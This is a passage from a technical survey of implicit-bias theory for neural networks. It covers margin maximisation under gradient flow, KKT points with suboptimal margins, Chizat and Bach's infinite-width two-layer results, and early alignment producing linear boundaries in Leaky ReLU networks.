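Their inequality for the smoothed margin does not rule out this behaviour. If we measure time by log ‖θ‖, the logarithm of the smoothed margin rises at a rate of at least L times the square of the turning speed. The total rise is finite, so the squared speed has a finite integral, but the speed itself may not. Similarly, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is not.

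In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), Ji and Telgarsky proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges. They assume that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure, a condition that excludes endless oscillation. Networks composed of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers meet this condition, but the Mexican hat function does not. For definable functions, a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality limits how flat the smoothed margin can be near its final value. The remaining rise in the margin then bounds how much further the direction can turn. Existing versions of the inequality did not cover functions that combine the ReLU with the exponential loss when the weights go to infinity, so Ji and Telgarsky proved new ones.

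The normalised score of every input therefore converges, and where the limit is not zero, the predicted label eventually stops changing. The theorem holds for any network width and any distribution of starting weights, but like the result of Lyu and Li, it requires that training has already fitted the data. It also gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the time at which the predictions stop changing.

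If the network's gradients do not change too abruptly, the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction as the weights. Ji and Telgarsky call this alignment. Their proof covers networks with the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², but not the ordinary ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Alignment is generally stronger than convergence to a KKT point, and it allowed them to drop the assumption about support vectors for deep linear networks.

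They also showed that a two-layer squared-ReLU network reaches a nearly maximal margin if two conditions hold at the same time during training. Every hidden unit must be within ε of its final direction, and every possible direction must have a unit of each sign within ε of it. The final margin is then within 4ε of the best that a network of any width can achieve. With ten input coordinates and ε = 0.1, covering all directions takes on the order of a billion units. Chizat and Bach avoid these conditions by letting the width go to infinity.

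In experiments on CIFAR-10, the normalised scores of the training examples settled in a version of AlexNet without biases. The theory covers this network, but not its training with SGD. The scores also settled in DenseNet and ResNet, two standard image networks with biases and skip connections, which the theory does not cover. This suggests that the result holds beyond the cases covered by the proof.

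### KKT points without the largest margin

The margin problem for a network is not convex, unlike that for a linear classifier, and its KKT points can have margins far below the largest possible. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two points labelled positive, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and a ReLU network with two hidden units. Suppose that at the start the first unit is active for both points and has a positive output weight, while the second is inactive for both.

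The second unit then gets no updates. Its weights stay constant while the first unit's grow, so its contribution to the direction of the parameter vector tends to zero. The first unit has to classify both points, so its weight vector turns to the direction (0, 1), halfway between them. To give both points a score of 1, it needs the weight vector (0, 2) and an output weight of 2, so the parameter vector has a squared length of 8. If each unit classified one point, the squared length would be 3.88. The normalised margin, which here is 1 divided by the squared length, is 0.125 at the KKT point and 0.258 at the best solution.

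The KKT point is not even a local optimum. Giving the second unit small nonzero weights and adjusting the first would shorten the weight vector while keeping both scores at 1. The KKT conditions still hold there because the second unit's output is a product of its two layers of weights, so when both are zero, a small change to them has no first-order effect on that output.

The gap can be arbitrarily large. If the points are (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the KKT point has a margin of 0.005, while the best margin is about 0.25. But with the original two points, such starts occur in only about 0.6% of runs when the weight vectors start in random directions and the output weights have random signs. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that training usually ends with a poor margin.

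Vardi and colleagues worked out which properties the limit of gradient flow is guaranteed to have for several kinds of network, including diagonal and convolutional ones. In a diagonal network, each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights, and in a convolutional network several hidden units share the same weights.

| Network | Margin at the limit of gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear, any depth | Largest possible |
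| Diagonal, linear, two layers | Largest possible if no hidden unit vanishes, otherwise perhaps not even a local optimum |
| Fully connected, ReLU, two layers | Perhaps not even a local optimum |
| Fully connected, ReLU, two layers, no hidden unit with an input of exactly zero on any example | Local optimum, perhaps not the largest |
| Convolutional, linear or ReLU, two layers | Perhaps not even a local optimum |
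| Diagonal, linear or ReLU, three or more layers | Perhaps not even a local optimum |

Even linear networks can therefore miss the largest margin when some connections are absent or share weights. Stronger results need special structure. Later papers identified the limit exactly for some Leaky ReLU networks on symmetric data, and *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) reports global optimality for two-layer ReLU networks with a single input coordinate and a skip connection.

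### Biases and skip connections

The homogeneity assumption excludes many common networks. In f(x) = vσ(w·x) + b, with σ the ReLU, doubling all the parameters multiplies the first term by 4 but the bias b only by 2. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, causes the same problem because the input and output grow at different rates. Ji and Telgarsky listed the extension to such networks as an open problem.

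Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, solved much of it for the exponential loss. They require only that the network be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than its output can. In the example, the first term can grow like ‖θ‖² while the bias grows at most like ‖θ‖. For gradient flow, they proved that a modified margin keeps rising and that the weights converge in direction. Their conditions cover ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation, as well as activations such as GELU.

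The drawback is a stricter starting condition. In the example with a bias, the average loss must be below e^(−‖θ‖)/n instead of 1/n. For 1,000 examples and ‖θ‖ = 10, the threshold drops from 0.001 to about 0.00000005. Training will eventually meet this condition if the normalised margin stays above some positive value, because log(1/loss) then grows like ‖θ‖² and the condition requires only growth like ‖θ‖. Cai and colleagues proved that training from zero meets the condition for one small two-layer network with skip connections, on symmetric, linearly separable data.

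They also proved that the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for a simplified network, which keeps only the fastest-growing terms of the original. In the example this network is vσ(w·x), without the bias. The bias therefore disappears from the limiting direction, as the noisy feature did in logistic regression.

This KKT result requires both the network and its simplified version to be continuously differentiable. That excludes the ReLU, and also smooth activations such as GELU in an ordinary two-layer network, because GELU approaches the ReLU as the weights grow. For gradient descent, the theorems allow any constant step size, but the network must be twice differentiable and the loss must already be small relative to 1 divided by the step size. Cai and colleagues left the question of alignment open. Their conditions exclude normalisation layers and softmax attention, so the theorems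 do not cover standard transformers.

Two 2026 papers extend the theory in other directions. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves a KKT result for mirror flow, a version of gradient flow that measures distances between weights differently. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* studies gradient descent with large steps on a very small ReLU network. Earlier large-step results for smooth, nearly homogeneous networks do not cover this network because it has kinks, and the convergence proof uses its particular geometry. Convergence is not guaranteed from every starting point at which the network can still learn, and the paper gives explicit conditions that prevent it.

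## Chizat and Bach: infinitely wide two-layer networks

In a finite network, gradient flow can end at a KKT point whose margin is far below the largest possible. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed that if a two-layer network has infinitely many hidden units that start out in every possible direction, and training converges, then the limit has the largest margin that any width allows. They assumed convergence without proving it and gave no bound on how long training takes.

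### From hidden units to a distribution

They write the network as an average over its m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/m)[φ(w₁, x) + … + φ(w_m, x)],

where w holds all the weights of one unit and φ(w, x) is that unit's output. A ReLU unit with input weights a and output weight b has φ(w, x) = b·max(0, a·x). The order of the units does not affect the average. All that matters is what share of the units has which weights, so a distribution of weight vectors describes the network completely. For a finite network, the distribution consists of m separate points. As m grows, the points can fill out a continuous density.

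This change of view makes the loss a convex function of the distribution, although it is not a convex function of the weights. In the example from the 2017 setting, averaging the weights of two networks gave a higher loss than the average of their losses. If we instead build a network from the units of both, in equal shares, its output is the average of their outputs. Its loss is then at most the average of their losses, because the loss is convex in the output.

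Convexity alone does not guarantee success, because gradient flow can only move units continuously through the space of weights. If all the units start with identical weights, they get identical updates and remain identical, so even an infinitely wide network behaves like a single unit.

Gradient flow on the units is also steepest descent on the distribution, if we measure the distance between two distributions by how far the units must move to turn one into the other. This is the Wasserstein distance, and the descent is a Wasserstein gradient flow. Over any fixed period of training, finite networks follow this flow more and more closely as they get wider, but the general bound on the gap between them and the flow grows exponentially with training time.

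Chizat and Bach study 2-homogeneous units (L = 2 in the earlier definition), so a unit with a weight vector of length r contributes r² times as much as a unit of length 1 in the same direction. We can therefore describe the network by how much mass, measured as squared length, lies in each direction θ. During training, the weight vectors change direction and length, so the mass in each direction grows or shrinks.

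### The variation norm and the kernel norm

The variation norm of a function f is the smallest total mass with which a network of any width can compute f:

‖f‖₁ = min ν(S), over all mass distributions ν with f(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) dν(θ) for every x.

Here S is the sphere of all directions and ν(S) is the total mass on it. The margin of f in the variation norm is its smallest correct score divided by ‖f‖₁. The largest possible value of this margin, γ₁, is also the largest normalised margin that a two-layer network of any width can have.

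The mass of a ReLU unit is ‖a‖² + b², but its output depends only on the direction of a and the product ‖a‖·b. For a given output, the mass is smallest when ‖a‖ = |b|, where it equals 2‖a‖·|b|. The variation norm is therefore the sum of ‖a‖·|b| over the units, up to a constant factor. In the comparison of optimisers, a limit on the sum of absolute values put all the weight on one coordinate. The variation norm similarly favours networks whose units share a few directions.

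Training only the output layer leads to a different norm. The input weights then keep their random starting directions, so the network is a linear classifier on the fixed features max(0, a·x). The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly, with the size of the classifier measured by the Euclidean length of the output weights. With infinitely many units, this length becomes the kernel norm:

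‖f‖₂ = min √(∫ g(a)² dτ(a)), over all g with f(x) = ∫ g(a)·max(0, a·x) dτ(a).

Here τ is the uniform distribution over directions, and g(a) is the output weight of the unit with direction a. Apart from a factor of 2, the variation norm has the absolute value |g(a)| in place of the square and the root, and it allows g to concentrate on single directions.

The two norms differ most for a function that a single hidden unit can compute. To approximate this unit, a network with fixed input weights has to concentrate its output weights on a small patch of directions around the unit's own. If the patch covers 1% of all directions, g must be about 100 there, so the integral of |g| is 1 and the kernel norm is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. If it covers 0.01%, the integral is still 1 but the kernel norm is 100. The kernel norm of the unit itself is infinite. Bach and Chizat explain in their review that the kernel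 norm is finite only for functions with at least d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of input coordinates. For 15 coordinates that means about eight derivatives, and a ReLU unit doesn't have even a first derivative at its kink.

### The theorem

The theorem has five conditions.

1. The loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic and exponential losses. It need not be convex, but its slope must not vanish on misclassified examples.
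2. The units are 2-homogeneous and smooth, and for every unit there is another with exactly the opposite output. They must also be able to fit any labels on the training inputs. The squared ReLU, ±max(0, a·x)², meets these requirements if no two inputs are identical.
3. The starting distribution puts some mass near every direction. Gaussian starting weights do this.
4. Training follows gradient flow on infinitely many units.
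5. Training converges in two respects. The share of the mass in each direction settles down, and so does each example's share of the gradient.

The limiting distribution then globally maximises the margin in the variation norm, whereas Lyu and Li guarantee only a KKT point. The margin of a finite network therefore tends to γ₁ as width and training time go to infinity. Either can go to infinity first, so the result does not depend on a particular relation between them.

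The fifth condition is the weakest part of the result. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction of the weights converges, but only for networks with finitely many weights. Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, points out that convergence of the examples' shares is unproved even for linear classifiers in general settings. Chizat and Bach proved only that if training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, but later papers sometimes leave this condition out. For example, *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes them as having proved that training forces convergence to such a classifier.

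### Why the best directions win

The proof compares how fast mass grows in different directions. Let pᵢ be example i's share of the gradient. On a suitable time scale, the mass at a direction θ grows exponentially at the rate 4J(θ), where

J(θ) = Σ pᵢyᵢφ(θ, xᵢ).

The mass in a direction grows faster if a unit there gives high correct scores to the examples with large shares pᵢ of the gradient. Once the shares have settled, the growth rates are fixed, and the directions with the highest rate end up with all the mass. As with linear classifiers, only the examples with the smallest score keep a share of the gradient. Because the margin problem is convex in the mass distribution, any distribution that meets these two conditions has the largest possible margin. The proof needs the fifth condition because the fastest-growing directions could keep changing if the shares did.

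The two positive points from the previous section, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), show how this works. There, gradient flow could put all the mass on one ReLU unit along (0, 1). When both points contribute equally to the gradient, J is 0.125 along (0, 1) and 0.258 towards either point, so even a tiny amount of mass in the better directions eventually outgrows the rest. An initialisation that covers every direction always includes some of this mass, which the two-unit network lacked.

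But this can take an extremely long time. Suppose the total mass starts at 1, with 99% along (0, 1) and the rest split between the two better directions. By the time the better directions have caught up, the average exponential loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If they start with a millionth of the mass, the loss at that point is about e^(−172,000). No computer could train for that long, so the largest margin can be the correct limit but irrelevant in practice. How quickly the margin improves depends on how much mass starts in good directions, and the theorem assumes only that some does.

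### What is proved for the ordinary ReLU

The ReLU has a kink at zero, so the main theorem does not cover it. Chizat and Bach proved a separate result for it under stronger assumptions. The result assumes a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, with the two classes some distance apart. Adding small random shifts to the training inputs would produce such a distribution. The starting input weights are uniform on the sphere, and the output weights start at +1 or −1. The two layers then stay equal in size during training, which keeps the input weights away from zero, where the unit's output has no well-defined slope.

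The result also assumes that the growth rates J(θ) and their slopes converge everywhere, which Chizat and Bach consider arguably too strong. This assumption can fail if the gradient ends up depending on only finitely many points, since the limit of J may then have kinks. There is therefore no proof that gradient flow finds the largest margin for an ordinary ReLU network trained on a finite dataset, even if training converges. The experiments all used ordinary ReLU networks, so they test the prediction outside the cases the main theorem covers.

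### Lazy training and feature learning

Networks can also behave like kernel classifiers when both layers are trained. If the starting weights are large, a small relative change is enough to fit the data. The network then behaves like its neural tangent kernel, with fixed features. Chizat and Bach call this lazy training. In feature learning, the hidden units instead turn towards useful directions, so the features change.

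In one experiment, Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network on points in the plane, with starting weights drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 40 and a small initial step size. The network first approached the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel, but later left it and approached the max-margin classifier in the variation norm. A single run in two dimensions is only an illustration, but it shows that training need not converge to the classifier it approaches first.

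### A bound for data with few informative directions

Chizat and Bach also showed why a large margin in the variation norm can lead to a low test error. They use the projected interclass distance Δ_r to measure how well the classes separate. Each projection of the data onto an r-dimensional subspace has a smallest distance between two points with different labels, and Δ_r is the largest value of this distance over all such subspaces. If two of 15 coordinates determine the label, Δ₂ can be as large as the gap between the classes in those two coordinates.

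Suppose that every input has length at most R and that the classes are at least Δ_r apart after the best projection. With high probability, the max-margin classifier in the variation norm then has a test error of at most

(C/√n)·(R/Δ_r)^((r+3)/(2−ε)),

plus smaller terms, where n is the number of training examples. Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1, and C depends only on r and ε. The same formula holds for the kernel classifier, but only with r = d.

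If the classes separate in r = 2 of d = 15 dimensions, the exponent is about 2.5 for the fully trained network and about 9 for the kernel classifier. If R/Δ = 10 and we ignore constants, the bound falls below 1 at about 10⁵ examples for the network and about 10¹⁸ for the kernel classifier.

The difference comes from the directions in which the hidden units can point. The proof constructs a function that is 2 on the positive examples and −2 on the negative ones, with slopes in between that get steeper as Δ_r shrinks. The norm of this function gives a lower bound on the margin. If the function depends on only two coordinates, the fully trained network can compute it with units that all point within those two dimensions, so the other 13 do not raise the variation norm. The kernel classifier's units point in all directions of the 15-dimensional space, and the proof has to use all of them to approximate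 the function.

The input dimension d does not appear in the bound's exponent or constant, but R usually grows like √d when we add coordinates of a fixed size, so irrelevant coordinates still make the bound worse. The 1/√n rate is also loose, since the test error can fall exponentially with n when there is a gap between the classes. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one classifier is better. A related task, in which the label is the product of two of d coordinates that are each positive or negative, provides firmer evidence. Telgarsky cites a proof that every kernel method needs about d²/ε examples to reach a test error of ε, whereas a classifier with the largest margin in the variation norm needs about d/ε. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, these are 40,000 and 2,000 examples, again ignoring constants.

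### Nine clusters on a grid

Chizat and Bach tested the prediction with ReLU networks of 1,000 hidden units. In the first two coordinates, the inputs formed nine round clusters on a 3 by 3 grid, each with a radius of 1/8 and a gap of 1/8 to its nearest neighbours. Each cluster got a random label. The remaining coordinates were uniform noise between −½ and ½. They trained both layers in one set of networks and only the output layer in the other.

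With only the two informative coordinates, the fully trained networks had decision boundaries made of straight pieces, and the others had smooth ones, as expected from the two norms. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error. Chizat and Bach varied the number of examples while keeping 15 coordinates, then varied the number of coordinates while keeping 256 examples, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They also trained networks of different widths and measured their margins in the variation norm, to check the prediction that the margin approaches γ₁.

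These results support the claim that training both layers helps when few directions matter, but they provide little evidence about the size of the bound. With 15 coordinates, R/Δ₂ can be as high as 15.5, and the bound, ignoring constants, then falls below 1 only at about 900,000 examples. The networks did well with far fewer. The data also has a structure chosen to suit the variation norm, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

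The clusters are usually not linearly separable, since a straight line can separate the classes in at most 58 of the 512 ways to label nine clusters. The theorem does not require a straight boundary, so it also covers complex features in the sense of Shah and colleagues. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses the ReLU version to study why networks neglect such features, so a preference for large margins and a preference for simple features do not obviously conflict.

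### Later bounds on width and time

Chizat and Bach obtained convergence rates only for two simpler kinds of training. If each unit keeps its starting direction and only its length changes, the gap to the best margin those directions allow shrinks like log t/√t after t steps. If only the output layer changes, the rate is 1/√t. Both results apply to gradient descent on the logarithm of the exponential loss, which is equivalent to taking larger steps as the loss falls. Fixing the directions is a severe restriction in high dimensions, because the number of units needed to have one near every useful direction grows exponentially with the dimension d.

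Telgarsky removed both the infinite width and the convergence assumption for a network of this kind. If the units' directions are fixed and there are at least about (4/γ)^d units, where γ is essentially the best possible margin, gradient flow reaches at least a quarter of the best possible margin. For γ = 0.1 and d = 15, this requires about 10²⁴ units. In simulations with 16 and 256 units, the units of the wider network turned less, which gives some support for keeping directions fixed. But Telgarsky wrote that handling units that can turn freely still seemed to need several new ideas.

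The same paper also has results for ordinary training at smaller widths. The table compares methods for learning the product of two coordinates, with d = 20 and a test error of 0.01. The numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Hidden units | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase SGD, first layer trained for one step | a constant number | 1.6 billion |
| Ordinary SGD on both layers | 400 | 40,000 |
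| Gradient flow with fixed directions | 10²⁶ | 2,000 |
| Infinite-width flow of Chizat and Bach, if it converges | infinite | 2,000 |

The two methods that need the fewest examples require networks too wide to build, and neither comes with a bound on training time. Ordinary SGD works with networks of realistic width but needs as many examples as the best kernel method.

Telgarsky's result for ordinary SGD also covers the ReLU, for which the 2017 theorem failed. On linearly separable data, a wide enough ReLU network trained with the logistic loss provably reaches a low test error at some point during training. The proof again adapts the perceptron argument, but its constants are much worse. For a margin of 0.1, the bound on the error rate becomes informative only after about 260 million examples, and a run of a billion examples requires about 270 billion hidden units. For gradient flow, a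 similar argument gives a positive lower bound on the final margin, which proves that wide networks escape some of the poor KKT points described in the previous section.

Other work has made progress on width or time separately, mostly for tasks other than margin maximisation. Bach and Chizat trained ReLU networks with 100 inputs to imitate a network with ten hidden units. The share of successful runs rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased above ten, so a moderate width seems to be enough in easy cases. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) proves that networks of polynomial width stay close to the infinite-width dynamics throughout training when the target depends on a single direction of the input. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) shows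 that about log n ReLU units suffice to fit n examples whose inputs are nearly uncorrelated, and gives a convergence rate.

Adding noise to the updates makes the analysis easier. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that noisy gradient descent on an infinitely wide network shrinks the gap to the optimum by a constant factor per unit of time. The noise keeps units from getting stuck, but it changes what training converges to, so the rate does not carry over to the flow that Chizat and Bach studied. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) gives a quantitative convergence result for training without noise, for a two-layer network that starts close to its target and whose output weights are all positive.

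Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the distribution of weights converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) extended this result to smooth activations such as GELU and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads, but they still assume convergence. The extended theorem cannot replace the margin theorem, because with the logistic loss the weights keep growing and their distribution never converges.

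Searching directly for the max-margin classifier might avoid these questions about training, but Chizat and Bach knew of no convex method that could find it in high dimensions. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem, training with weight decay, and the algorithm gets within a logarithmic factor of the best solution. Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights and so, in a wide network, the variation norm.

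## When a nonlinear network learns a linear boundary

Several papers since the 2017 theorem show that, on certain kinds of linearly separable data, a Leaky ReLU network of ordinary width learns a straight boundary, although it could represent far more complicated ones. This happens because its hidden units gather in two directions, one for each sign of the output weight. The 2017 theorem does not show which function the network learns. Chizat and Bach had earlier identified the limit for some infinitely wide networks, and that limit can have a bent boundary.

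### Two clusters of hidden units

Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, studied the network from the 2017 theorem, which has fixed output weights v and −v. They trained it with 100 hidden units on separable points in the plane. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the units formed two tight clusters and the boundary was almost straight. With a standard deviation of 30, no clusters formed and the boundary was bent.

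The simplest pair of clusters consists of one unit with weight vector w and a positive output weight, and one with −w and a negative output weight. Together they compute

σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x) = (1 + α)(w·x).

If z = w·x is positive, the left side is z − (−αz). If z is negative, it is αz − (−z). Both equal (1 + α)z, so the two kinks cancel and the pair computes a linear function.

The boundary can be straight even when the clusters do not point in opposite directions. If all the positive units share the vector w and all the negative ones share u, the score is a positive multiple of σ(w·x) − σ(u·x). The Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so the score is positive exactly when w·x > u·x, and the boundary is the line (w − u)·x = 0. The score can be nonlinear, however. With w = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and α = 0.5, the points (2, 1) and (−1, −2) are equally far from the boundary, but σ(w·x) − σ(u·x) is 1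 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

Real clusters have some width. Sarussi and colleagues proved that if every unit lies within r of its cluster's average, w̄ or ū, the network and the linear classifier w̄ − ū assign the same label to every input x with |(w̄ − ū)·x| ≥ 2r‖x‖. For r = 0.1 and ‖w̄ − ū‖ = 10, their labels can differ only for inputs within about 1.1 degrees of the linear boundary.

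### From low loss to clusters

The theory of Lyu and Li, and of Ji and Telgarsky, describes training only after the network has fitted the data. Sarussi and colleagues showed that SGD with the logistic loss reaches that stage on separable data, for any width, step size and starting weights. Counting updates, as in the 2017 proof, doesn't work for this loss, so they bounded the number of passes through the data in which some example still has a loss of at least ε. With n examples, SGD gets the average loss below ε within C·n⁴/ε² updates. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this is 10¹⁶ updates even if C is 1, and C depends on the width. The theorem therefore guarantees that SGD eventually succeeds but gives little indication of how long training takes.

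To explain the clusters, they used the KKT conditions. At a KKT point, the weight vector of a positive unit j is

w_j = v Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is the slope of unit j on example i, either 1 or α. The coefficients λᵢ are the same for every unit. If all the positive units give each example an input of the same sign, they also have the same slopes, and therefore the same weight vector. The same holds for the negative units. Sarussi and colleagues proved that gradient flow ends with two perfect clusters if, from some time on, the units in each group agree in this way with a fixed minimum margin. The units may start this stage far apart. But the agreement is an assumption about the course of training, and they did not prove in general that it occurs.

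### Early alignment on symmetric data

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues proved that the clusters form if the data are symmetric, meaning that for every example x, the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. Gradient flow trains both layers on the logistic loss. If the starting weights are small enough, a network with m ≥ 2 hidden units converges in direction to the max-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 99.8% for ten units. In the remaining cases, all the units join the same cluster. The theorem gives no numerical limit on the size of the starting weights.

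While the weights are tiny, every score is close to zero, so all the examples have the same influence and the units do not affect one another. Let μ be the average of yx over the training set. On symmetric data, the identity for a pair of units makes the equations for a hidden unit with weight vector w and output weight a linear:

dw/dt = c·a·μ and da/dt = c·(w·μ), with c = (1 + α)/4.

The part of w along μ and the output weight a reinforce each other and grow exponentially, while the part of w perpendicular to μ does not change. If a unit's weights start at about 0.000001 and grow to 0.01, the perpendicular part is still about 0.000001, so the unit points within about 0.006 degrees of μ or −μ. This is called early alignment, and it happens while the network's scores are still negligible.

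The direction μ can differ from the max-margin direction. If we add (6, 0), labelled +1, and (−6, 0), labelled −1, to the four points of the first section, the max-margin direction is still (1, 1), but μ is (3, 1). The units therefore first align in a direction 27 degrees from their final one. Since all the units in a group now point the same way, the network behaves like one with two hidden units. As its scores grow, the examples with the smallest scores dominate the gradient, and the two groups turn towards (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

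The comparison with two units is accurate only for a limited time. To cover infinite training, Lyu and colleagues also proved that once the weights are large and their direction is close to one that locally maximises the margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin.

Symmetry also makes the network with the largest normalised margin linear. For any network f, the function (f(x) − f(−x))/2 averages f's scores for the correct labels of x and −x, so its smallest score is no lower than f's. By the identity for pairs, this function is linear. A network with twice as many units can compute it without a longer weight vector, so its normalised margin is no smaller than f's.

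The KKT conditions alone would not give this result. For the positive points (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and their negatives, one KKT point of a ReLU network is

f(x) = ½max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ½max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁).

The network with the bent boundary has a normalised margin of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for the linear solution. Lyu and colleagues constructed similar examples for the Leaky ReLU. Small starting weights lead gradient flow to the solution with the larger margin.

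### Three points that reduce the margin

Without symmetry, early alignment can lead to a poor margin. Lyu and colleagues proved that for any linearly separable dataset, adding three suitable points makes gradient flow started from small weights converge to a linear boundary whose normalised margin is smaller than the largest the network could achieve.

For example, let the original data be (1, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0), labelled −1, with α = 0.5. The added points are (20, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), all labelled +1. The point at (20, 0) dominates the average, so the units align with the horizontal axis. The positive examples also have more influence on units with positive output weights, which respond to them with slope 1 instead of α. By the time these units have grown a millionfold, the units with negative output weights have grown only about 1,600-fold. Smaller starting weights make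 this gap larger.

The limit is a network that acts like a single hidden unit, ½σ(x₁). Its boundary is the vertical axis, which is the best linear boundary, but its normalised margin is only 0.05 because the data points (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) lie very close to that axis. A network with two units along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with positive output weights, would have a margin of 0.115. Its boundary is bent and would pass 0.41 from the two data points instead of 0.1. As these points approach the vertical axis, the learned network's margin tends to zero, while the two-unit network's stays above 0.08.

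### Nearly orthogonal data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replaced the symmetry assumption with near-orthogonality. They fixed the output weights and required the inner product of any two inputs to be very small, at most α³/(3n) times the squared length for n inputs of equal length. They proved that gradient flow then converges to a network with a linear boundary from any starting weights.

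The proof uses the formula for w_j above. If the inputs are almost orthogonal, the inner product of w_j with example i depends almost entirely on that example's own term. This term has the same sign as the label yᵢ for positive units and the opposite sign for negative units, so every positive unit classifies all the training examples correctly and every negative unit misclassifies them all. Sarussi and colleagues had to assume this agreement within each group, but here it holds at every KKT point. Each group therefore shares one weight vector, and the weight matrix has rank at most two. The solution is also unique and has the largest normalised margin.

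The linear classifier with the same boundary need not have the largest margin among linear classifiers. With equal numbers of positive and negative units, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 of the largest possible, or 75% for α = 0.5. All training examples have the same score, so every one is a support vector.

The condition on the data is severe. For 100 examples with independent Gaussian coordinates and α = 0.5, it requires roughly 90 million coordinates, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The required dimension grows roughly with the square of the number of examples.

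Results for gradient descent with finite steps use the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. It is 1 when all the rows lie along one line. For a smoothed Leaky ReLU and small starting weights, Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings the stable rank below a constant independent of the width in one step and keeps it there. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) removed the smoothing in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* and showed that the stable rank of each group tends to 1, though only at a rate of 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

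On nearly orthogonal data there is only one KKT direction, so Schechtman and Schreuder's result implies that SGD with a constant step size also learns a linear boundary, provided the normalised margin stays positive.

### What changes with the ReLU

With the ReLU, two clusters no longer guarantee a straight boundary. Researchers have worked out the limit for orthogonally separable data, in which inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. As Lyu and colleagues show, every KKT point with at least one active unit of each sign then computes the same function,

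f(x) = max(0, p·x) − max(0, q·x),

where p is the shortest vector that gives every positive example a score of at least 1, and q is the same for the negative examples. On the four points, p is (1/3, 1/3) and q is −p, so f is linear. If we keep only (2, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, −2), labelled −1, p is (0.4, 0.2) and q is (−0.2, −0.4). Both units are then off in a wedge of 37 degrees around (−1, 1), where the score is exactly zero. A Leaky ReLU network with the same two weight vectors would have a straight boundary.

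Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) showed in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that the time the units need to align on such data grows at most like log n for n examples, and that the loss then falls like 1/t. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) followed training to its limit in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* and extended the result to more than two classes. Each group of units learns the max-margin direction of its own class, again from small starting weights.

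Kou and colleagues proved that on nearly orthogonal data, gradient descent keeps the stable rank of a ReLU network below a constant. The stable rank need not tend to 1, and if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, it tends to about 2. A ReLU unit that starts with a negative response to an example never learns from it, so each unit learns from a random half of the examples in its class. The units in a group therefore remain different, and the proof of a straight boundary does not apply. Frei and colleagues conjectured that the boundary may not be straight for the ReLU.

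Two papers find a similar division by label. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that the network splits into two sub-networks, each active only on examples whose labels have its sign. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows the same for high-dimensional regression with finite steps. After the first step, the positive unit trains only on examples with positive targets.

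Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that alignment occurs on general datasets, for both the ReLU and the Leaky ReLU. They also constructed a simple dataset that gradient flow from small weights never fits, even with infinitely many units and unlimited time. The units start out in every direction, as Chizat and Bach require, but alignment moves them away from directions needed later to fit the data.

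### When a straight boundary is the wrong one

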